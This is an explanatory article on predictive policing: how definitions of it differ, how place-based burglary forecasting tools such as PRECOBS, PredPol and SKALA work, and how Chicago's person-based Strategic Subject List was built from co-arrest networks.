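# Predictive policing: how forecasts about places differ from forecasts about people

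## What counts as predictive policing

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts to decide where police go, or whom they pay attention to, before they know of a crime. Some tools make forecasts about places. They mark small areas of a city where a crime such as burglary is more likely than usual over the coming days, and patrols then visit those areas. The German burglary software PRECOBS is one example. Other tools make forecasts about people. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which police ran from 2012 to 2019, ranked residents by their estimated risk of involvement in a shooting.

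Long before the term "predictive policing" existed, police stuck pins in maps and kept lists of repeat offenders. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes a 1980s programme in Washington, D.C., that succeeded in arresting repeat offenders more often. The study of that programme did not examine whether the extra arrests reduced crime. Crime maps meanwhile moved onto computers, and by the early 2000s researchers were testing "predictive crime mapping".

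The name caught on at the end of the 2000s. *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 guide for police departments by the US research organisation RAND, credits the idea to the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and its chief, William Bratton, who by 2008 was speaking publicly about using data to anticipate gang violence. Bratton worked on the concept with federal officials, including the acting head of the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency. The NIJ held symposiums on it in Los Angeles in November 2009 and in Rhode Island in June 2010. According to a July 2026 overview by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, the NIJ funded seven police agencies in 2009 to develop forecasting models, and in 2011 it backed working versions in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana.

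Much of the technique came from commerce. RAND gives the example of Walmart, which studied past purchases and learned to stock up on duct tape, bottled water and, less obviously, strawberry Pop-Tarts before a storm. Police hoped to find similarly unexpected patterns in their own files.

Some specialists disliked the word "predictive" from the start. A group of crime analysts and academics who advised the NIJ met in Arizona a month before the Los Angeles symposium. *Geospatial Technology Working Group Meeting Report on Predictive Policing* (Wilson, Smith and colleagues, 2009) records their worry that the term suggested more precision than was possible. Some of them preferred "forecasting". RAND agreed in principle, reasoning that a forecast is reproducible and a prediction mostly intuitive, but kept "predictive policing" because the police had already adopted it.

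### Recorded crime and hot spots

Nearly every forecast starts from recorded crime, meaning crime that someone reported to the police or that officers found themselves, and that the police then entered in their files. Strictly, such a forecast predicts recorded crime, which is an uneven part of all the crime that happens. A burglary usually reaches the files because the victim reports it. A drug sale usually reaches them because an officer saw it, so the number of drug offences on file for a street depends partly on how often police go there. As the R Street Institute puts the general problem, police data show where police have looked. Even the data on well-reported crimes are distorted. RAND gives the example of burglary reports that bunch between seven and eight in the morning, which may be because burglars are busy at that hour or because owners are arriving to discover the night's break-ins.

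A hot spot is a small area with a high concentration of recorded crime, though no rule sets its size. To map robberies in Washington, D.C., one project used Excel to divide the city into cells 250 metres long and take a weighted average of six months of robbery reports in each. It coloured the top 2 per cent of cells red, and cells further down the top tenth orange or yellow. Cells need to be large enough to include the places of interest but small enough to help a commander place patrols. RAND points out that treating the whole city as one hot spot would capture every future robbery but give patrol officers no new information.

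### RAND's definition and its rivals

RAND's guide to predictive policing defines it as the use of analytical techniques, mainly quantitative ones, to identify likely targets for police intervention and to "prevent crime or solve past crimes by making statistical predictions". The guide describes making predictions as only half of predictive policing, with the other half being what police do about them. Hollywood, who had worked on the guide, later turned this into a two-part definition with Saunders and Hunt: a model that uses an algorithm to find instances of raised crime risk, and a prevention strategy meant to reduce that risk.

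The second element is there because a forecast can be correct and still prevent nothing. The place or time may be too vague for a patrol to use, the prevention strategy may not work, or officers may ignore the forecast. Nancy La Vigne, then head of the NIJ, argued in 2024 that the kind of policing that follows a prediction matters as much as the prediction.

RAND sorts the methods into four categories, according to what they predict:

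- **Crimes.** These methods forecast places and times of raised risk.
- **Offenders.** These pick out people likely to offend in the future, such as parolees at high risk of reoffending, and also gangs likely to attack one another soon.
- **Perpetrators' identities.** These match suspects to crimes that have already happened. An analyst may search databases with part of a number plate, or link burglaries with similar features into a series, or estimate from the sites of a series where the offender has a base.
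- **Victims.** These estimate who is likely to suffer crime, from people who live or work near dangerous places to people in violent homes or people who are themselves involved in crime.

For most of these tasks, the guide pairs a simple method with an automated one. An officer who reads gang reports and anticipates a reprisal does by hand what a statistical model of gang attacks does by computer. RAND found a near one-to-one match between older and newer methods, so sophistication alone is a poor test of whether a method counts as predictive policing.

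Most later writers use fewer categories. Carleton, Cunningham and Thorkildsen (2020), in *The Use of Predictive Analytics in Policing*, divide the field into place-based and person-based approaches. A place-based forecast is a statement that recorded crime of some type is more likely than usual in a given area during a given period. A person-based forecast is a statement that a named person is more likely than others to commit a crime, or to be the victim of one, during a given period. RAND's "crimes" category is place-based and its "offenders" category is mostly person-based. Its "victims" category can be either, since an analyst can identify likely victims from the places they frequent or from their own histories. Gangs fit neither description well. Wilson and colleagues had named three units of analysis, the individual, the group and the place, but later writers have largely stopped discussing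 the group.

Other definitions from the same fifteen years are looser or tighter than RAND's. At the 2009 symposium, John Morgan, who directed science and technology at the NIJ, proposed a working definition that covered "any policing strategy or tactic" using information and advanced analysis for forward-thinking crime prevention, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *A National Discussion on Predictive Policing*. Participants disputed this definition, which would probably cover every modern police department. A 2009 NIJ call for funding proposals was nearly as broad, covering tools and tactics that improve what police know about people or places before a crime.

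Some scholars define predictive policing narrowly, by place and time alone. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a June 2024 workshop, includes several speakers' definitions. The sociologist Sarah Brayne's general definition covers only where and when crime is likely, though she defined a person-based kind separately. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe included the police response in his definition of the place-based kind, in which officers go to the forecast place at the forecast time with the expectation that they will deter or detect crime there. Another speaker, Scott, kept all four of RAND's categories but did not include the police response.

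| Definition | What police forecast | Police response included? | Solving past crimes included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan, 2009 | Not specified | Yes | No |
| NIJ funding call, 2009 | People or places | Yes | No |
| RAND, 2013 | Places and times, offenders, perpetrators, victims | Yes | Yes |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2016 | Any instance of raised crime risk | Yes | No |
| Brayne, 2024 | Places and times | No | No |
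| Ratcliffe, 2024 (place-based kind only) | Places and times | Yes | No |
| Scott, 2024 | Places, offenders, perpetrators, victims | No | Yes |

David Weisburd, the criminologist who chaired the workshop's planning, opened it by saying that the field lacks a clear, shared definition. A city council that bans "predictive policing" would ban quite different things under Morgan's definition than under Brayne's, and anyone evaluating whether the practice works must first decide which programmes to count.

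Predictive policing can be defined as a forecast of crime risk, made from data by a set procedure, combined with a police action meant to prevent the crime. The forecast and the action are the two elements from Saunders and colleagues, and the set procedure comes from RAND's remark about reproducible forecasts. Under a set procedure, two analysts with the same data and the same rule get the same forecast, whether the rule is a large statistical model or a few lines of arithmetic.

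### The boundary with neighbouring methods

Intelligence-led policing is the broadest of the concepts related to predictive policing, and the closest to it. In an intelligence-led force, analysts interpret information about crime, managers use the analysis to set priorities, and officers act on them. Saunders and colleagues treat predictive policing as one form of this, in which analysts use a statistical model to interpret the information and the force then runs a prevention programme. But an intelligence-led force can also act on an informant's tip about a warehouse, which involves no forecast made by a set procedure. The analysts who met in Arizona asked how the new idea differed from intelligence-led and data-driven policing, and concluded only that the strategies overlapped. The National Institute of Justice presented predictive policing as borrowing from these older models.

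Courts, prisons and probation services have forecast behaviour for much longer than police have. Their risk assessments apply a statistical formula to a person's record to help decide a sentence, a prison placement or the terms of supervision. These assessments involve a forecast and a set procedure but no police action, because a judge or probation officer uses the result. The people assessed are also different, since someone awaiting sentence has already pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, whereas the people on Chicago's list were not necessarily under any supervision. Saunders and colleagues report that researchers had warned about these instruments even in their original setting, because their designers meant them for managing institutional resources, not for targeting individuals.

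Some cases are harder to classify, such as when an analyst maps last month's burglaries and a commander sends tomorrow's patrols to the densest cluster. The police are acting on data, but sources disagree about whether anyone has made a forecast. *The Predictive Policing Symposium*, an article in an NIJ bulletin, classes patrols at the sites of past crimes as reactive and contrasts them with software that anticipates new ones. Carleton and colleagues list hot spot mapping among the place-based approaches, yet describe forecasting as a step beyond finding patterns in past crimes. RAND holds that the map already contains a prediction that crime will occur where it has occurred before. This seems right, because sending a patrol tomorrow based on last month's cluster assumes that the cluster will last.

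When police plan patrols from a pin map of past crimes, this counts as a simple kind of predictive policing if a rule picks the areas, such as the top 2 per cent of map cells by weighted count. It does not count if a commander looks at the pins and chooses by eye, even if the patrols end up on the same street. Commercial software can be closer to a pin map than its publicity suggests. News coverage of PredPol, the best-known American product, emphasised the arrest of suspected car burglars in a parking garage, as though the program had foreseen the crime. According to RAND, the software sent officers to the area because car burglaries had recently happened there.

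A gang list that officers compile by hand does not count as predictive policing, because it follows no written rule and often makes no forecast either. The entry "belongs to this gang" describes the present, and becomes a forecast only when somebody reads it as "likely to shoot or be shot". Officers usually do stop, watch or warn the people listed. Campaigners tend to ignore the distinction between these lists and predictive policing. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime*, a British campaign page, groups police gang matrices with facial recognition and the mining of social media as technologies that undermine the presumption of innocence. That grouping is useful for examining what happens to the people listed, but less useful for judging forecasts, because nobody can test the accuracy of an unwritten rule.

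A list can count as predictive policing even if it doesn't rely on sophisticated software. The LAPD once ran a scheme that gave people one point for certain outcomes, such as a police contact, and treated those with more points as a greater threat. Anyone could add up the points on paper, but the scheme followed a set procedure and the total served as a risk score, a number that ranks people by estimated risk and need not be a probability.

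The definition of predictive policing also affects which evidence counts. Focused deterrence is a strategy in which police warn the people they think most likely to be involved in violence and offer them help. The R Street Institute classifies it as predictive policing, which makes the strategy's good results evidence for person-based forecasting. Saunders and colleagues observe that police and community workers, not statistical models, chose the people in the programmes that produced those results. Under the definition above, most of that evidence therefore concerns a related method rather than predictive policing.

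Software that names a suspect for a past burglary uses data and a set procedure, and it leads to police action, but it makes no forecast, because the burglary has already happened and the only uncertainty is who did it. RAND counts such tools as predictive policing. The R Street Institute, reviewing RAND's categories thirteen years later, calls this one less a forecast than an investigative aid. The narrower definition fits better with detective work, since detectives reasoned from clues to suspects long before computers. Under that definition, the New York Police Department's Patternizr, which helps analysts link related burglaries, robberies and thefts across precincts, is not predictive policing. It would be if analysts used a linked series to estimate where the same burglar would strike next and sent a patrol there to stop him.

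### What has become of it by 2026

The best-known early systems are gone. Chicago ended its list in 2019, and the LAPD dropped PredPol, which it had helped to develop, in 2020. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had supplied to 38 US law enforcement agencies over nearly three years. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and its clients later passed to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector. Weisburd told the 2024 workshop that police agencies had largely stopped using the term "predictive policing", perhaps because of public criticism, but still used data to anticipate crime.

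SoundThinking's current product, ResourceRouter, puts patrol areas on officers' phones and in-car computers, alongside warrants and building gate codes. It meets both parts of the definition, although the company markets it on a page titled *Predictive Policing Alternatives*. That page describes patrol areas drawn from "high-probability crime areas", and SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Proactive Patrol* describes the tool as automating patrol location forecasts. The software models major crimes such as robbery and burglary but leaves out minor offences, because records of minor offences depend more on where police choose to enforce the law. According to SoundThinking (2025), the number of customers more than doubled in 2024.

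The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025) announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would predict where knife crime is likely. The government asked for prototypes by April 2026 and a working system by 2030, with £4 million for the first stage. The Spectator Australia's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) describes a later, person-based plan, citing a Telegraph report that police would use "predictive analytics" to identify the 1,000 men in England and Wales who pose the highest risk to women and girls.

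In the United States, the term "predictive policing" is still used, now for work that stretches its meaning. Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive includes a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media on Border Patrol units. According to the report, the units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If those stops aim to find an offence already under way, the units' work is closer to investigation than to forecasting.

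## How place-based tools make a forecast

A place-based forecast needs a pattern in past crime that will probably continue. Hot spot maps use the simplest pattern, that places with a lot of recorded crime tend to keep having it. Burglary shows a second pattern that moves around a city from week to week, and most forecasting tools used by German and Swiss police forces rely on it.

### Near repeats

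After a burglary, other homes in the neighbourhood face a higher risk for a short time. Criminologists call a crime a near repeat when it follows a similar one nearby and soon after. They have found near repeats in several countries, for bicycle and car theft as well as burglary. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023), an evaluation of a German forecasting trial, summarises earlier studies of burglary. In most of them, the raised risk reached no further than 100 to 400 metres and lasted between seven days and a month.

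Zurich's city police calculated that 70 per cent of the burglaries in their area had another one within 400 metres and seven days, but some burglaries in a dense city will fall close together by chance, so the count alone does not prove that there is a pattern. Researchers therefore compare the real records with shuffled ones. The Near Repeat Calculator, a free program written by Jerry Ratcliffe, keeps every burglary's address and every date but randomly reassigns the dates to the addresses many times. If the real records contain more close pairs than almost all of the shuffled versions, chance is an unlikely explanation. The Zurich police used this program and concluded that near repeats were significantly more common in their city than chance would explain.

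Near repeats are more useful for forecasting in some places than in others. Hamburg's criminal police office found that near repeats there mostly happened within a day of the first burglary, and it rated their value for prediction as low. A victim who is away for the weekend will not have reported the first burglary by then.

Near repeats have two proposed explanations. Under the "boost" account, the same offenders return. A burglar who has succeeded in a street knows its layout, its escape routes and roughly what its residents own, so a second break-in there is less risky than one in an unfamiliar street. Some criminologists compare such burglars to animals that forage in one patch until it yields too little. Under the "flag" account, some homes or streets stay attractive to burglars because, for example, hedges hide the back door or the locks are poor, so several burglars may independently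 choose the same street.

Egbert and Krasmann (2019), in *Predictive Policing. Eine ethnographische Studie*, studied police forecasting in German-speaking countries through interviews, observation and documents. They point out that a force that only wants to deter burglars does not need to know which account is right, since a patrol is equally useful either way. They also note that the software's promoters usually argue from the boost account, even though police solve too few burglaries to know much about who commits the repeat burglaries.

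The choice between the accounts does matter for the design of a forecast, however. If the flag account explained everything, the same streets would be at risk all year, and a map of past burglaries would be enough. The shuffling test suggests that something short-lived is also involved. Shuffled records keep the busy streets busy, so lasting attractiveness cannot explain why burglaries bunch together in the same week. A returning offender is the obvious explanation, though a school holiday that empties one suburb could also attract unconnected burglars at the same time.

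### Setting up PRECOBS

PRECOBS, short for Pre Crime Observation System, is a commercial program that forecasts near repeats of residential burglary. A German company, the Institut für musterbasierte Prognosetechnik in Oberhausen, developed it in 2011. Before a force can use the program, it has to be fitted to the force's own records, usually from the past five years. In Bavaria, it was fitted to records of 45,000 burglaries from six years.

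The set-up produces a set of areas and a catalogue of criteria. The criteria come from comparing past burglaries that led to near repeats with those that did not, and they cover the stolen goods, the method of entry, and the location, including the type of home. Criteria that point towards a near repeat are called triggers, and those that point away from one are called anti-triggers.

Egbert and Krasmann explain that a smashed window counts as an anti-trigger because a professional would avoid the noise. Bulky or nearly worthless loot also suggests an amateur, as do signs that the burglary arose from a personal relationship. A single anti-trigger is enough for the system to rule out a burglary as the likely start of a series.

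Berlin's police built a similar program, KrimPro, that gives each burglary a points score instead. A burglary loses 50 points if the thief took clothes or food, gains 150 if bank cards are missing, and gains 300 if the police report mentions drilling. A burglary in which the thief drilled through the lock and took only a coat would score 250. Under the PRECOBS rule, the coat would cancel the forecast if the catalogue listed clothes as an anti-trigger. The points system uses more of the evidence when the signs are mixed, but it is harder for an officer to check than the PRECOBS rule.

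PRECOBS can issue automatic alerts only in near-repeat areas, which are places where near repeats were common in past data. To choose these areas, the developer runs a retrospective test, making forecasts for a past period and comparing them with what happened. In Zurich, the developer used three years of records to forecast burglaries in the fourth. PRECOBS then goes live only in areas where the test forecasts were accurate enough.

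Burglary patterns change with the seasons, and in Baden-Württemberg burglars are most active in the dark evenings of November and December. PRECOBS therefore has separate winter and summer settings, which switch when the clocks change. The developer recalculates the areas and the criteria each time. According to Gerstner and Dohse, only about 31 per cent of the territory covered in the first winter of the Baden-Württemberg trial was still included two winters later.

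The areas are also small. They covered 0.94 per cent of the land in the mostly rural Swiss canton of Aargau and about 10 per cent in Basel-Landschaft. The number of burglaries that fall inside them matters more. Gerstner, in *Using Predictive Policing to Prevent Residential Burglary*, counted those in or just around the near-repeat areas during the first six months in Baden-Württemberg. They made up 63.9 per cent of 274 burglaries in the city of Karlsruhe, but only three out of 69 in the rural district of Calw. Where burglaries are rare, past records contain few near repeats to learn from, so the program can forecast almost nothing in the countryside.

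One part of the set-up may be unnecessary. After a second trial in Baden-Württemberg, Gerstner and Dohse suggested that location in a near-repeat area might do more to make the forecasts possible than the burglar's method. If so, the trigger catalogue contributes less than its detail suggests.

### From a new burglary to an alert

In daily use, PRECOBS needs only the address, the date and time, and the catalogue features that officers enter when a victim reports a burglary. In Baden-Württemberg, the program imported new cases directly from the police case system three times a day. Zurich's city police kept PRECOBS on a computer outside the police network so that their IT department would not have to check every update. An analyst had to transfer the new cases each morning.

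After each import, the program compares the new burglaries with the catalogue. If the features match and the burglary lies in a near-repeat area, PRECOBS automatically makes a forecast. A police officer called the operator then checks whether the forecast is plausible and accepts or rejects it. During the first six months in Baden-Württemberg, operators accepted 183 of 206 forecasts.

An accepted forecast becomes an alert, which the operator sends to the local police station. The alert contains a map, details of the original burglary and suggested patrol times. The map shows a circle with a 500-metre radius around the burglary, and the alert usually lasts seven days, including the day of the burglary. A tighter setting of 400 metres and 72 hours is meant for officers searching for suspects. The police decide separately what patrols do inside the circle.

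Speed matters because near repeats come quickly. In the first Baden-Württemberg trial, the median time from burglary to alert was 20 hours, only two of which came after the data import. Where near repeats occurred, the median gap after the first burglary was 50 hours. Most alerts therefore went out in time to be useful, but no alert can go out until the victim reports the burglary.

To meet a data protection requirement, the PRECOBS program in Baden-Württemberg assigned each burglary to a unit of at least five households and worked with those units instead of exact addresses. Its forecasts therefore did not refer to individual homes.

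Each near-repeat area has a fringe area 500 metres wide around it. In the fringe area, PRECOBS shows the operator which recent burglaries match the trigger criteria but does not issue alerts automatically. The operator can create an alert by hand, and it looks the same to the local police as an automatic one. Operators can also make a "free" forecast for a place outside both areas, though they did so only four times in the first trial.

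Many PRECOBS alerts are therefore partly human judgements. In Stuttgart, operators created more alerts by hand than the program generated. These manual alerts start from the same criteria as the automatic ones but also depend on the experience of whoever is on duty, so only the automatic alerts fully follow a set procedure.

PRECOBS uses no machine learning. Its rules stay fixed between seasonal updates, and the operators Gerstner interviewed said they could usually understand why the program had raised an automatic alert. Doing without machine learning is not unusual, since Statewatch's *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit* reports that most of the predictive systems it covers use classical statistical methods.

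Baden-Württemberg's police also loaded PRECOBS with neighbourhood data bought from a marketing company, including unemployment rates and the share of migrants. According to Gerstner and Dohse, these data were meant to help operators judge the context of an alert and played no direct part in triggering the automatic forecasts. They could influence an alert that an operator created by hand.

### One burglary, step by step

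The following case is invented, including the criteria in the catalogue.

On Tuesday 14 November, a couple return to their ground-floor flat in an apartment block at 6:30 pm and find the balcony door forced open with a crowbar. Cash and jewellery are missing. They last saw the flat intact at 3:30 pm. The police take a report that evening and enter it in the case system.

The next import is at eight on Wednesday morning. The program assigns the burglary to a unit covering the whole apartment block of twelve households. It then checks the burglary against the catalogue, where forcing a door with a crowbar and stealing cash and jewellery are both triggers, and an apartment block is neutral. There is no anti-trigger, and the block lies inside one of the near-repeat areas in the winter settings, so the program makes an automatic forecast.

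The operator reads the report for any sign that the burglary is not part of a series. If the couple had named a relative with a grudge as the suspect, she would probably reject the forecast. They have not, so she accepts it, and the local station has the alert by ten o'clock. The alert covers a circle of about 0.8 square kilometres until the end of Monday 20 November. It forecasts a higher risk of burglary than usual in that circle, but does not identify which home is at risk or who might break in.

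Small changes to the case would have changed the result. If the thief had smashed the window and stolen an old microwave, the anti-triggers would have prevented a forecast, even at the same address. If the block had stood 200 metres outside the near-repeat area, it would have been in the fringe area, where there would have been an alert only if the operator had created one. In a village ten kilometres away, the same burglary would normally have led to no forecast or alert, however professional it looked.

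### The aftershock model behind PredPol

PredPol, the American product that later became Geolitica, does not sort burglaries into professional and amateur. It adapts a model that seismologists use for earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the chance of further ones nearby, and the effect fades with time. Two of the company's founders, George Mohler and Jeff Brantingham, published the crime version with colleagues in 2015. It divides a city into square cells with sides of 150 metres and calculates a rate for each cell:

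λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the cell at time t, for example in crimes per day.
- μ is the background rate, which is the cell's usual level of crime regardless of what has happened lately. Each cell has its own.
- Σ means that the model adds up one contribution for every earlier crime in the cell. The time of each earlier crime is tᵢ, so t − tᵢ is the time that has passed since.
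- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
- ω determines how fast the effect fades. With a larger ω, more of the extra risk comes in the first few days.

To estimate μ, θ and ω, the computer starts with a guess. It uses the guess to calculate the probability that each past crime belonged to the background and the probability that an earlier crime set it off. It then recalculates the three numbers from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

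For example, suppose that θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, so that the effect of a crime halves about every seven days. Cell A has a background rate of 0.005 burglaries a day, or about two a year. It had one burglary yesterday and another four days ago, which add about 0.027 and 0.020 and raise its rate to 0.052. Cell B has a background rate of 0.03 a day, or about eleven a year, but no recent burglaries, so it ranks below cell A today. If neither cell has another burglary, A's rate falls below 0.03 within a week, and B ranks higher again.

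For each shift, police receive a map with the highest-ranked cells marked as boxes. The rates are useful mainly for this ranking, because even the top cell in the example has only about a one-in-twenty chance of a burglary on a given day.

The two parts of the formula correspond roughly to the two accounts of near repeats. The background rate represents places that stay attractive to offenders, and the sum represents the short-lived risk after each crime. A police force using the model does not have to choose between the accounts, because the calculation estimates how much each contributes. But it cannot identify the cause, because a burst of burglaries by unconnected offenders would raise the sum just as a returning burglar would.

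The aftershock model needs only the type, place and time of each recorded crime. This makes it easy to apply to other offences, such as car theft, but the model leaves out evidence that PRECOBS uses. For example, it treats a burglary by a jealous former partner as just as likely to lead to another as one by a professional gang. In the published version, a crime raises the rate only in its own cell, so a burglary just across a cell boundary has no effect.

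The formula treats every recorded crime as a sign of future crime, however the police learned of it. Offences that officers discover while patrolling forecast areas can therefore affect the next forecast.

### Scoring the surroundings

Risk terrain modelling starts from the features of a place instead of its recent crimes. Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy, criminologists at Rutgers University in New Jersey, developed it. The analyst divides a map into cells and lists features that might attract crime or make it easier, such as bars, bus stops, car parks and empty buildings. A statistical model then compares each feature with past crime, keeps the features associated with more crime, and gives each a weight. The weights of the features near a cell combine into its risk score.

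In an invented city, cells near a bar have three times the usual rate of robbery, and cells near a bus stop have one and a half times the usual rate, after allowing for the other feature. A cell near both would score 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 1 for a cell near neither. The score is relative, so it does not give the chance of a robbery tonight.

A score based on features such as bars and bus stops can be high before anyone has recorded a crime in the cell, for instance when a new bar opens. Because these features rarely move, the score can help a city decide where to improve lighting or place regular patrols over the coming months, but it doesn't respond to a burglary series that began a few days ago.

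Egbert and Krasmann are wary of these methods because some, including risk terrain modelling and the American product HunchLab, look for correlations with little theory to guide them. Their concern is fair for a model that searches hundreds of variables, because some will match past crime by chance. It applies less when an analyst chooses a short list of features for stated reasons, although the forecast then depends heavily on that choice.

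North Rhine-Westphalia's state criminal police office tried to start from theory when it developed SKALA, a system for evaluating crime and anticipating the situation, between 2015 and 2017. The developers collected criminological theories that might explain burglary, worked out what data each would require, and kept only the theories whose data they already had or could buy. These included the near-repeat hypothesis and the routine activity approach, according to which a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who would intervene.

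SKALA forecasts burglary for residential quarters of about 400 households. It combines police records with information that the office bought from a marketing company about residents, buildings, transport links, purchasing power and mobility. One variable identifies households with two incomes and no children, whose homes are probably empty during the day. The software's decision trees sort the quarters through a series of yes-or-no questions about these variables. It produces new forecasts every Monday.

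The project cost about €512,000. It began in Duisburg and Cologne, added three more cities in 2017, and expanded across the state in 2018. The developers also extended the forecasts to car theft and commercial burglary. Despite the additional data, the near-repeat hypothesis remained the most important basis for the burglary forecasts, according to one of Egbert and Krasmann's interviews. Even with the additional data, the developers could not build useful models for the countryside, partly because there were too few burglaries.

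The designs differ most in how much they need to know about a place and how much about a crime:

| Tool or method | What each forecast covers | Crime data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS | A circle of 500 metres, usually for seven days | About five years of burglaries for the set-up; then the place, time, stolen goods and method of entry of each new one, and the type of home | None for automatic alerts |
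| PredPol | A cell of 150 by 150 metres, for one shift | Type, place and time of past crimes | None |
| Risk terrain modelling | A map cell, often for several months | Places of past crimes, to estimate the weights | Locations of features such as bars and bus stops |
| SKALA | A quarter of about 400 households, for one week | Burglary records | Residents, buildings, transport links, purchasing power, mobility |

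None of the four tools needs a suspect's name. SKALA comes closer to describing people than the other three because it uses data about residents' incomes and households, but its forecast is still about an area.

### Where police have used PRECOBS

Zurich's city police were the first to adopt PRECOBS. They became interested in near repeats after Kate Bowers, a British crime researcher, spoke at a prevention forum in the city in 2008, and they began testing the program in 2013. Rising burglary figures then made it attractive to German politicians. Egbert and Krasmann trace its spread up to April 2019:

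| Force | Trial | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| City of Zurich | From November 2013 | Regular use from autumn 2014 |
| Bavaria (Munich and the Nuremberg area) | October 2014 to July 2015 | Regular use from autumn 2015 |
| Basel-Landschaft | November 2014 to February 2015 | Regular use from March 2015 |
| Aargau | One year | Regular use from November 2015 |
| Baden-Württemberg (Stuttgart and Karlsruhe) | From October 2015 | Stopped after December 2016; second trial from August 2017 |
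| Saxony (Leipzig) | One year of live testing from March 2019 | Evaluation planned |

The cantonal police of Zurich and Zug had just begun trials of a newer version, PRECOBS Enterprise. Bavaria started using it in 2019 and planned to extend its forecasts to street crime, based on risk terrain modelling as well as near repeats.

Several German states, including Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia, Hesse and Lower Saxony, built their own tools instead of buying PRECOBS. Hesse's program scores each burglary on 29 factors, and officers in Lower Saxony can consult theirs on tablets in their patrol cars. Except for SKALA, North Rhine-Westphalia's tool, these programs closely resemble PRECOBS because they also forecast near repeats from police records.

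Baden-Württemberg's first trial ended when its licence expired. Gerstner and Dohse give the inconclusive evaluation as part of the reason for not continuing. By the time of the second trial, burglary had also fallen. Police in Germany recorded 167,136 residential burglaries in 2015 and 116,540 in 2017. Other European countries saw similar falls, including some that did not use such software. Near-repeat tools react to an initial burglary, so the fall led to fewer automatic alerts in Baden-Württemberg.

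In Switzerland, Basel-Landschaft gave up PRECOBS in 2020 because it no longer met the canton's growing requirements for crime analysis, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Precobs* (2023). The entry does not mention Zurich or Aargau ending their use of it, and it names a different developer, LogObject.

It is unclear whether any police force still uses PRECOBS in 2026. In a report published in 2023, Gerstner and Dohse describe it as in use in Bavaria and several Swiss cantons, but they last checked the report's web sources in 2020. Burglary in Switzerland began to rise again in 2022, which could revive interest in forecasting it. The canton of Solothurn considered PRECOBS but chose Picar, a program that maps crimes and compares images.

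## How person-based tools make a forecast

A person-based forecast depends on a pattern in people's records that will probably continue. Police files show whom officers have arrested, at what age, for what offence and with whom. The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List used only records of who had been arrested together. Later versions relied mainly on each person's own history, so the list's 2013 and 2016 scores meant quite different things.

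### Co-arrest networks

The list grew out of research the sociologist Andrew Papachristos had been publishing since 2009. In a slightly later paper, *Network exposure and homicide victimization in an African American community*, Papachristos and Wildeman (2014) combined five years of homicide and police records from a high-crime part of Chicago. They linked people who had committed offences with each other to form a network of 3,718 people. One connected part of the network contained less than 4 per cent of the community's population but 41 per cent of its gun homicides.

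A person's odds of dying by homicide also fell by 57 per cent with each extra tie separating them from a homicide victim. If the odds were 1 to 100 for someone directly tied to a victim, they would be about 1 to 233 for someone two ties away and 1 to 541 for someone three ties away.

There are two plausible reasons why a victim's friends are at higher risk, and they resemble the boost and flag accounts of near repeats. Violence may spread from person to person, for example when the friends retaliate and become targets themselves. Or people who offend together may share the same dangerous streets and quarrels, so that one man's death reveals his friend's risk without adding to it. If violence spreads, the days after a shooting matter most, and a list that police draw up once a year will miss them.

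Arrest records are also an incomplete guide to who knows whom. A network built from them can miss close friends who were never arrested together and link strangers picked up in the same raid. Northwestern IPR (2021), a report from Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, treats co-arrest only as a proxy for social connections. Of 416 people who suffered gunshot wounds in Chicago in about two weeks of summer 2020, the researchers could place 214 (51 per cent) in a co-offending network, and only 129 had a co-arrest tie to anyone else.

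### Version 1: two counts and a curve

The Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) built the first model from Chicago police records, with money from the National Institute of Justice. The model forecast only whether a person would be a homicide victim, not whether they would kill someone.

The model had two inputs, both counts of links to homicide victims. If police arrested Adam and Ben together in 2010 and someone killed Ben in 2012, Adam has a first-degree link to a victim. If police also arrested Adam with Carl, but never Carl with Ben, Carl has a second-degree link to Ben.

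For each person, the model added up the links from the past five years, giving more weight to recent ones. IIT then fitted a quadratic curve, in which the estimated risk rises increasingly fast as links accumulate. In an invented example, someone with n links has 1 + 5n + 2n² times the risk of an ordinary resident, so one link multiplies the risk by 8, two links by 19, ten by 251 and thirty by 1,951.

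The real curve had the same problem. In early tests, some people with many links appeared to have thousands of times the general public's odds of becoming a homicide victim over two years. Saunders and colleagues thought that these figures probably came from the shape of the curve and were not accurate estimates. Very few people have dozens of links, so there are hardly any deaths to check the top of the curve against, and a quadratic still keeps rising there. Anyone whose estimate exceeded a cap received the score "500+", which removed the most extreme numbers but also any ranking among the people above the cap.

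The police then reviewed the results. Their Deployment Operations Center was supposed to give each of the 22 police districts its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone with a score of 500 or more. That rule would have produced at least 440 names. The list that went out on 26 March 2013 had 426, because staff also drew on police intelligence and left out some people with high scores. Districts with few high scorers received people with lower scores. IIT's formula was fixed, but the final list also depended on human judgement, much like the PRECOBS alerts that operators create by hand.

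Saunders and colleagues report that the people on the list were, on average, 22 or 23 at their latest arrest and had 19 arrests. They had about one first-degree link and seven second-degree links each. Most of the links behind a typical score were therefore to victims whom police had never arrested with the listed person, and whom he may not have known.

Hollywood told the 2024 National Academies workshop that people on the list were about 500 times more likely than the average resident to become homicide victims. That figure fits the maximum score better than the typical one, since the average score on the list was 269.

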